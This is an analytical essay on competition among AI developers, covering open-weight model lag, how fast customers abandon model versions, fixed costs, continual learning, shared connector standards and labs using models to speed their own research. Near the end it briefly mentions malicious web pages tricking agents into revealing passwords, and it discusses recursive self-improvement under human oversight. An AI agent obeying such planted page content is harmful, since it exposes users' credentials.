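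| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

The lag has no clear trend. It also depends on when it is measured, because it grows until the next strong open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

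Open-weight models are further behind in some fields. In October, the best of them on a cybersecurity version of the ECI was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored 160 against the leaders' 171. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts that lag at six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart report a trial with 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, in which open-weight models struggled even when the task was well defined. A general index can therefore understate how far open-weight models lag in the work customers pay most for.

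### Six developers with different data

Meta owned Facebook and Instagram throughout the period in the table, yet its position changed a lot. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1 405B was about one point behind the leading Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick was almost 12 points behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and no better than a model DeepSeek had released the previous December. Meta then recovered most of the lost ground with a new series, Muse Spark. Meta's user data can't explain both the fall and the recovery, though it may have helped at every stage.

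Google was more than nine points behind at the end of 2023, despite owning Search and YouTube. It led the index briefly in March and again in November 2025, then fell back and recovered again. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design and law. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first and described Google's Gemini 4 Neon as an impressive improvement, but overrated. If Google's archives gave it a lasting advantage, other factors often outweighed that advantage.

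Anthropic reached first place with few consumer users, so a developer doesn't need the most popular chatbot to build the best model. But many programmers used Claude, and if coding sessions are more useful for training than casual chats, Anthropic's success could be evidence for a data feedback loop.

xAI, now SpaceXAI, almost caught up within about two years of its founding. Its Grok 4 was 0.6 points behind OpenAI's best model in July 2025. A year later, Grok 4.5 was 8.6 points behind the leader, even though the company had trained it partly on usage data from Cursor. DeepSeek entered with far fewer users than OpenAI and came within three points of o1 in January 2025, about a month after o1's full release.

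Thinking Machines had the least time of these newcomers. Its model Inkling scored 148.7 in July 2026, almost 14 points below Claude Fable 5, or about a year's progress at the recent rate. The company also had less money and computing power than the leaders, so its lack of users is one of several possible reasons for the gap.

The other cases have the same problem, because these companies differ in data, computing power, staff, money and management, and there are fewer companies than plausible combinations of causes. Some of the causes are also correlated, since a company with many users usually has more revenue to spend on chips. DeepSeek and other newcomers may have gained from leaders' data indirectly through distillation, which would make user data look less valuable than it was.

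The result also depends on what counts as user data. If all users count, Meta should have better models than Anthropic, but it doesn't. Counting only coding sessions fits Anthropic's success much better, but choosing that measure after seeing the results doesn't test it. The cases rule out the simple claim that the company with the most users always has the best model. They can't show how much worse any of these models would have been without user data.

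### How quickly customers leave a model

Sales records can show whether customers follow better models. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major company, and a buyer can switch by changing one piece of text. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) followed 358 model versions there from February 2024 to October 2026. Each version is a fixed set of parameters that doesn't wear out, so it loses value mainly when customers find something better.

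Zhang and colleagues called a version "frontier" if it was in the top tenth for capability when it was released. They tracked its share of revenue starting four weeks after launch, to give customers time to adopt it. The median frontier version lost half its share within 12 weeks and three quarters within 20. After a year it had about 4% of its original share.

OpenRouter's total revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, so a falling share didn't always mean falling income. The median frontier version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than it had four weeks after launch. But OpenRouter grew faster than the large developers. If it had grown at their rate and each version's share had been the same, the fall would have been 67–78%.

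The researchers explain the speed of the decline with a short formula:

yearly rate of decline = θ × (1 − s) × g

Here θ measures how strongly buyers respond to capability, s is the version's own market share, and g is how much rivals improve in a year. The estimate of θ is 2.74 for each standard deviation of capability, so a model that is one standard deviation better than another gets about 15 times the other's share at the same price (e^2.74 ≈ 15). With g at 1.03 and s at 0.016, the formula gives a rate of 2.8, which leaves a version with 6% of its initial share after a year. The study's central estimate from actual sales is 3.2, which leaves 4%.

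Zhang and colleagues estimated who gained the lost share. As a baseline, they used versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices hadn't changed. They assumed that these were as attractive as the week before, so if they lost share, the alternatives must have improved. By this method, newer versions from rival companies took 84% of the share a frontier version lost in its first year. The developer's own newer versions took 14%, and price changes to older versions accounted for almost none of the loss.

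The estimate of four fifths for rivals depends on these choices. Allowing for customers' preference to stay with one developer raises the share attributed to that developer's own new versions to about a third, with the rivals' share still at 79%. Using only versions at least a year old as the fixed point cuts the rivals' share to 53%. Rivals remain the largest cause in each case, but the four-fifths figure is imprecise.

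### A developer's lead fades more slowly

Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025. Four weeks after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the older model had only a quarter of that share. A company can therefore keep its customers as they move from its old model to a newer one.

Anthropic had the largest revenue in 106 of 116 weeks, and its share ranged from a third to two thirds. It kept that position by releasing new models, often soon after a rival did. Zhang and colleagues describe the market as a stable group of a few large firms that has not tipped to a single firm. In early 2026 the market was about as concentrated as one with three firms of equal size.

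They also measured how long a developer's lead in capability lasts. They found 47 releases that clearly raised a company's position relative to the five leading developers, then tracked that position as everyone released more models. The average gain was 0.51 standard deviations at first, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year.

Across several versions of this test, a developer's lead shrank by roughly 40–50% a year, while a single model version lost 96% of its revenue share. Methods, staff, data and infrastructure carry over to a developer's next model, which probably explains much of the difference. The estimate doesn't separate the effect of data from that of the other factors. It is also imprecise, and one version of the test is consistent with no shrinkage at all. Still, the best estimates suggest that leads shrank rather than compounded.

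The developer's extra revenue did not measurably decline within a year, although that estimate is also very uncertain. Customers may stay with a company for a while after its technical lead has shrunk, and their payments would help fund its next model even if their data did not improve it.

### Why role-play and translation look different

Customers replace models much faster for some uses than for others. The figures below are for frontier versions' share of tokens within each use.

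| Use | Share of classified tokens | Time for a version to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 9 weeks |
| Science | 10.3% | 15 weeks |
| Role-play | 9.7% | 29 weeks |
| Legal work | 0.9% | 22 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | No measured decline |

Demand for capability was strongest in programming, where users can see that a better model fixes more bugs. Translators may already have a model that is good enough. This would explain some of the difference, but the researchers' formula also predicted a steady decline in translation, and they found none.

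Slow adoption is part of the explanation. In role-play and translation, many versions were still gaining users for much of their first year, which hides any later decline. When Zhang and colleagues measured from each version's peak, role-play versions lost half their share in about 12 weeks, while translation versions still lost share very slowly. So role-play customers seem to be slow to adopt new models more than unwilling to leave old ones.

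### What easy switching leaves out

OpenRouter attracts buyers who want to be able to switch. It doesn't cover ChatGPT and other consumer apps, or large companies with negotiated contracts. Zhang and colleagues expect companies that have built a model into their own systems to switch models more slowly. In consumer apps, an old version can disappear even faster because the developer changes the default model for everyone, but the users stay with the same developer.

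Easy switching should also help a data feedback loop in one way, because a better model quickly gains users. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict training on business customers' text, so most of what these buyers type probably doesn't improve the next model. The marketplace shows that customers follow capability, but not what would happen if a developer trained on all of its customers' text.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found widespread multi-homing in the same marketplace between January and April 2025. Two coding tools, Cline and Roo Code, and two chat apps, SillyTavern and Shapes Inc, each used several companies' models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular model in both coding tools, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was already a strong second.

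The data combines all of an app's users, so it doesn't show what each person did. If half of Cline's users always chose Claude and the other half always chose Gemini, the app would still appear to use both. Multi-homing by apps makes entry easier for a new developer, but it doesn't prove that individual users have no loyalty.

Some of Fradkin's results suggest that developers' leads do last. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of GPT-4o and DeepSeek's models didn't visibly change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also remained popular at $3 per million input tokens, although Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored higher on a coding test. Customers may have valued something the test didn't measure, such as how well Claude worked with their tools. Fradkin studied only three releases over three months, whereas the finding that rivals take most of a version's share comes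 from tracking versions for a year.

### Shares of tokens, spending and visits

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, at an average of about six times the price of open ones. Customers evidently paid for more than the small differences in test scores, perhaps for reliability, familiar tools or a company they trusted.

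That preference didn't protect the largest companies' share of use for long. Four leading US labs had reportedly fallen to 23% of OpenRouter's traffic by July 2026. The two figures cover different groups of models, so they don't measure one continuous decline. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports a sign of the same change outside OpenRouter. By August 2026, the hosting company Fireworks was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March.

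A small share of tokens can still bring in a large share of revenue. If the four labs had 23% of tokens and charged six times as much per token as everyone else, they would receive 64% of the money. Customers may be using cheap open models mostly for simple, high-volume work and paying the leaders for harder tasks.

Businesses and consumers have favoured different companies. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's share of business spending on access to language models had risen from 12% in 2023 to 40%, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50% to 27%. Google's share was 21%. Among consumers, the web analytics firm Similarweb put ChatGPT's share of visits to AI chatbot websites at about 65% in January 2026, down from 87% a year earlier, while Gemini's rose from about 6% to more than 20%.

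These estimates are about a year old, and counts of web visits leave out app users. They show OpenAI losing share in both markets, though to different rivals. Neither change looks like a market tipping towards the company that started with the most users. High spending by Anthropic's existing customers fits the business figures, but it doesn't show whether their data improved Claude.

### Rising fixed costs as another explanation

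A market can end up with a few large firms even if neither users nor data give any of them an advantage. Evans compares AI with the manufacture of computer chips and airliners. Each new generation of these products is harder and more expensive to develop, and most companies eventually stop trying. Dozens of firms once worked at the leading edge, but airlines now buy most large jets from Boeing or Airbus, and TSMC has a near monopoly on the most advanced chips.

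Evans uses two rules of thumb to explain what happened in the chip industry. Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, so each transistor became much cheaper. Under Rock's Law, the cost of an advanced chip factory doubled every four years. Chips became better value for customers, but companies needed more capital to compete at all.

The number of firms that can survive is limited by

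n ≤ M / F

where M is what the whole industry earns each year before fixed costs, and F is what each firm must spend to stay at the frontier. As an invented example, imagine an industry with room for 24 firms. Over 20 years, Rock's Law makes F 32 times as large. If M only quadruples, there is room for three firms at the end (24 × 4/32 = 3). A chip in this example is worth the same to a buyer however many other people own one, so the number of firms falls without any network effect.

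Training costs also recur, because customers soon move to newer models. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a model that cost $1 billion to develop must be earning revenue at a rate of roughly $3 billion a year four weeks after launch to repay its cost before customers leave, assuming that 60% of revenue remains after the cost of running the model. A company that can't sell at that scale loses money even if its model is excellent.

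The final training run is a small part of the expense. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates that OpenAI spent $8.3 billion and Anthropic $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025. Each figure was more than ten times the estimated cost of the final runs for the models the company released that year. Thinking Machines' $2 billion would have covered about three months of OpenAI's spending on this computing.

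DeepSeek seems to be a counterexample to the idea that large developers keep their leads. It reported spending about $5.6 million to train the model underneath R1 and another $294,000 on reinforcement learning, according to Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. One estimate of GPT-4's training cost was $79 million. But DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research and failed experiments, so it understates the full cost of development, and later analyses questioned its claims.

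A developer also needs enough computing capacity to serve its customers. Moonshot AI paused new subscriptions after it released Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand exceeded its capacity. Taboga argues that computing capacity, distribution, switching costs and proprietary data still protect large incumbents. Share prices after the release fit this view. Over three days, shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that depend heavily on selling models, fell by 35% and 17%, while shares in the more diversified Alibaba and Tencent fell by about 1%. Other news also affected markets in those days, so the release may not have caused all of the difference.

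Rising costs have not yet reduced the number of strong developers. By Epoch AI's scores, four companies had a model within ten points of the best at the end of 2024, when o1 had just opened an unusually wide gap. Six did at the end of 2025, and eight did in August 2026. Revenue has also grown quickly. Zhang and colleagues use annual growth rates of 3x for OpenAI's revenue and 4.5x for Anthropic's. Investors also cover developers' losses. If M grows as fast as F, or investors keep paying, the industry can support as many firms as before.

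Evans isn't sure that AI will follow the path of the chip industry. There could instead be a huge number of models of different sizes, many of them free and running on people's own devices. Chip factories also don't illustrate the effect of fixed costs alone, because a manufacturer learns from each batch and wastes fewer chips in the next. That resembles a data feedback loop, except that the manufacturer learns from production rather than watching its customers.

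The two explanations differ on which companies should survive if investors become less willing to cover losses. If fixed costs matter most, companies with too little revenue should drop out first, while Google and Meta could continue on profits from their other businesses even if their chatbots learn little from users. If user data matters most, even companies that spend heavily on computing power should fall behind if they have few useful interactions with users.

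## Whether continual learning or app ecosystems would create a network effect

Evans sees no network effect among AI developers today, but thinks the most likely source of one is continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after its release. An app ecosystem could have a similar effect if an assistant's users attracted outside services and those services attracted more users, as happened with Windows.

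### What models can't keep from experience

A programmer who corrects a coding agent on Monday may have to make the same correction on Tuesday. The model can use the correction while it is in the context window, but the improvement disappears once the correction leaves the window, as *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out. A memory feature can save a note to remind the model, but the note doesn't make the model more skilled. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), the Berkeley researcher Parth Asawa gives the example of coding agents that reread a company's entire codebase in every new session.

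Developers update models after release. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts the usual interval between updates at weeks to months, though Cursor has done it within hours. Updating after every conversation is difficult because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material degrades what the model learned earlier. *CLaaS* (2026) cites research in which larger language models forgot more than smaller ones, although the largest model tested had only about 7 billion parameters.

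One remedy is rehearsal, which mixes old examples with the new ones. *CLaaS* does this with a model's own past experiences in use. Another is to freeze the original parameters and train a small addition called an adapter. For one block of parameters W, the common LoRA method uses

W + BA

where B and A are two narrow blocks whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. With B and A each 8 numbers wide, the adapter has only 64,000, or 0.4% as many.

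Adapters reduce forgetting but don't prevent it. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin and colleagues at Meta (2025) taught a small model new facts and retested it on general questions it could answer before. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training and by 71% with LoRA, a type of adapter. It fell by only 11% when they stored facts in a large bank of memory slots and changed just the slots most specific to the new material.

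Models can also help write their own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write notes on what followed from it, and train on those notes. The model then had to answer questions about the passage without seeing it. It got 32.7% right before this training, 33.5% after training on the passage alone, and 47.0% after training on its notes, once it had practised writing useful ones. But after many such updates in a row, the model got worse at answering questions about earlier passages.

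These experiments used small models and mostly tested facts, which are easier to teach than the judgement an employee gains in a year on the job. It is also hard to tell how broadly to apply feedback from real users. If someone writes "too long" under a legal summary, the lesson might apply to that summary, to all of that person's requests or to everyone's legal summaries. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* treats this as a central problem and tries to limit each change to the situations the feedback supports.

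### Who benefits from what a model learns

Whether continual learning creates a network effect depends on who receives the improvement. Some lessons are useful to everyone, while others are useful to only one customer and might even be trade secrets.

| What a model learns on the job | Who could benefit | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of a software library breaks older code | All programmers who use it | Data feedback loop |
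| A common tax form rejects a certain date format | Everyone who files the form | Data feedback loop |
| Where a company keeps its payment code | That company | Switching cost |
| How a manager wants reports arranged | That manager's team | Switching cost |

If a developer pools the lessons from different users, the expectations effect in Hagiu and Wright's model could apply fully to language models. An incumbent could then win because people expected it to, since its product would improve while they used it.

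If what a model learns from a customer is used only for that customer, switching providers could be harder than it is with today's memory features. A customer can paste saved notes into a rival's assistant, but an adapter works only with the model it was trained on. The customer could keep the original records and use them to train the rival's model, though this would take time and computing power.

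Much of the most valuable experience would probably be private. A model used at a bank for a year would learn about the bank's clients and methods, which the bank wouldn't want to make available to its competitors' assistants. A developer could try to pool general skills and hold back the confidential details, but it would need the bank's permission and a reliable way to separate the two.

### Would the first developer run away with the market?

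The first model to learn on the job could gain a runaway lead by improving fastest, attracting more customers and then learning from them too. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts that a complete solution to continual learning appearing "out of nowhere" would be "game set match", a phrase he credits to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. But he expects one developer to make partial progress instead, and rivals to work out the method by using the product and soon have their own versions. He compares this with models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 showed in 2020 and developers have been improving ever since. He thinks human-level continual learning may take another 5 to 10 years.

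Views differ on how hard the problem is. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel that it is a major obstacle, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is also less sceptical than Patel. The difficulty affects how long a first mover's lead would last, because a slow, gradual solution gives rivals more time to copy each step.

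But copying the method doesn't give a rival the leader's experience. Suppose a leader starts learning from its users six months before its rival does, and each user contributes the same amount every month. Suppose also that the error rate is proportional to total experience raised to the power of −0.1, as in the weaker case used earlier. The table shows how much lower the leader's error rate would be than the rival's.

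| | One year after the leader starts | Five years after |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of users | 7% | 1% |
| The leader has ten times as many users | 26% | 21% |

The six-month head start almost disappears, as Patel would expect, but the effect of having more users remains. Quick copying therefore lets a developer catch a first mover of its own size, but not a much larger one. A startup that invented continual learning could even lose its lead to whichever incumbent copied the method and applied it to the most customers.

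Faster updates alone wouldn't make the lead grow without limit. In the earlier example, a loop with a strength of 0.4 eventually multiplied an initial lead by about 1.7. Updating every day instead of every few months would only make the lead reach that size sooner. For the lead to keep growing, the strength would have to reach 1, which could happen if models learned much more from each conversation than they do now. The experiments on user feedback found mostly modest gains, but they used short chats and clicks. A model could learn a good deal more by completing a month-long project and seeing which of its decisions worked out.

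Continual learning could also make the practice tasks that vendors sell less important. Vendors now sell these tasks to several developers, which helps rivals keep up with one another. Patel argues that there is no point in training models in advance on skills such as using Excel if they will soon be able to learn them on the job. The best training material would then come from customers' workplaces, and a newcomer couldn't buy it from a vendor.

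### Apps, shopping and agents

OpenAI has tried several times to attract outside developers to ChatGPT. It introduced plugins in March 2023 and dropped them about a year later. In January 2024 it opened the GPT Store, a directory of customised chatbots, by which time users had made more than 3 million. In the autumn of 2025 it let Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT, and then added apps from companies such as Canva, Spotify and Zillow. Agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse go further by acting through accounts that the user connects.

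According to Evans, OpenAI hopes that people will use their ChatGPT account to link all these services together. This would be an indirect network effect if services came to ChatGPT because it had the most users, stayed away from smaller assistants, and so gave new users a reason to choose ChatGPT. The second condition is the hard one to meet. A service will support an additional assistant if

n × m > c

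where n is the number of customers it expects to gain there, m is the profit from each, and c is the cost of supporting that assistant. As an invented example, take a profit of $2 per customer. A software company in the 1990s that had to spend $1 million rewriting its program for a second operating system needed 500,000 customers on it. If connecting to a second chatbot costs $5,000, 2,500 customers are enough. Evans makes the same point without figures. Supporting both OpenAI's and Google's standards takes much less code than making an app for both iPhones and Android phones, and an AI model can write much of it.

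Evans has other doubts about the plan. Complicated services don't fit well into a simple standard format, because sooner or later an unusual case requires the service's own screens and a human decision. Many companies also don't want to become an invisible supplier to someone else's assistant. For example, the grocery service Instacart makes all of its profit from advertisements, which customers wouldn't see if an agent ordered the ingredients for a recipe for them.

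### Why open standards weaken the effect

A shared standard reduces c further. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way for AI applications to connect to outside data and tools. Without a standard, connecting 100 services to five assistants could take 500 separate connectors. With a shared standard, each service and each assistant needs to implement it only once, for a total of 105 implementations.

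OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025 and later built ChatGPT's apps on it. Google announced support in April 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers (programs that make a service available to assistants) and handed the standard to a foundation. Katz and Shapiro's theory would have predicted that OpenAI would resist, because it had by far the most chatbot users. Its adoption of a competitor's standard suggests it didn't expect to gain much from keeping connections exclusive to its own products.

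Some services appear on more than one assistant. Canva and Figma offered connections to Claude in July 2025 and apps in ChatGPT that October. Walmart and Etsy both agreed to sell through ChatGPT in 2025, and in January 2026 both backed a shopping standard that Google introduced for Gemini and its search engine. These are large companies that can easily afford a second connection, so these examples don't show what small developers do. A listing on several assistants also doesn't show that customers use the service equally on each.

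An agent may not need a connector if it can operate a website as a person does. On WebArena, a test of such tasks, Marro and Torr report that the best score rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%. They conclude that a company can no longer keep assistants out just by refusing to build a connection. A company can still go to court, as Amazon did in November 2025 when it sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site for its users. Marro and Torr also warn that malicious web pages can trick agents into revealing passwords, and that people could become locked in to an agent system instead of a website.

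Some advantages of size would survive a shared standard. The company whose assistant has the most shoppers could negotiate exclusive discounts, so each shopper would benefit from the others. It could also add features to the standard that work only in its own product, which Evans compares to Microsoft's "embrace and extend". And if personal agents start arranging meetings or sales with one another, a company that let its agents deal only with each other would create a direct network effect, like a telephone company that refused to connect calls to its rivals' customers.

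Connected accounts create only a switching cost. A person who has linked email, a calendar and a bank to one agent has to authorize those accounts again when moving to another, regardless of how many people use either agent.

### When a model speeds up its developer's research

Korinek and Vipra describe a loop in which a lab uses its best model to develop the next one. This loop could widen a lead, but it is not a network effect or a data advantage because it does not require users or exclusive data. Kothari sees early signs of it and expects it to favour whichever lab has the best models at the time.

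Anthropic has published the most about using AI to develop AI. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. By another of the company's measures, from September 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

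Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress. If AI makes a share p of the work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

With k at 8, research goes about 1.8 times as fast if p is 50% and 4.7 times as fast if p is 90%. The speedup therefore depends heavily on how much of the work people still do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. They found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

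Anthropic discussed the loop in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its sale of shares. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) takes its headline, that Claude now writes 90% of its own code, from this filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, as the core of Anthropic's business plan. By his account, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

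Anthropic added a warning to the filing on 2 November. 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) quotes the warning at length. Anthropic wrote that it had previously failed to notice a large acceleration in its research in time, and that its next models might soon meet its own threshold for dramatic AI-driven progress, though it had concluded that no existing model did. It also wrote that it didn't intend to let Claude design frontier models without meaningful human oversight, which would keep some of the human bottleneck in place. A company selling shares has a reason to make its technology sound powerful, but it can face lawsuits if it misleads investors.

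The loop widens a lead only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals do. Rivals have strong models of their own and can pay to use the leader's public ones, so the leader's extra speed comes mainly from models it hasn't released. Suppose a developer is four months ahead and would normally lose 45% of its lead, or 1.8 months, in a year, which is about the rate that Zhang and colleagues estimated. If its research ran 15% faster than its rivals', it would gain those 1.8 months back that year and keep its lead at four months. If its research ran 30% faster, the lead would grow to almost six months.

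Nobody outside the labs knows how large this difference in speed is. It would grow if a developer kept its best models to itself for longer, and a newcomer such as Thinking Machines would then fall further behind even if it had the same data and as many users.
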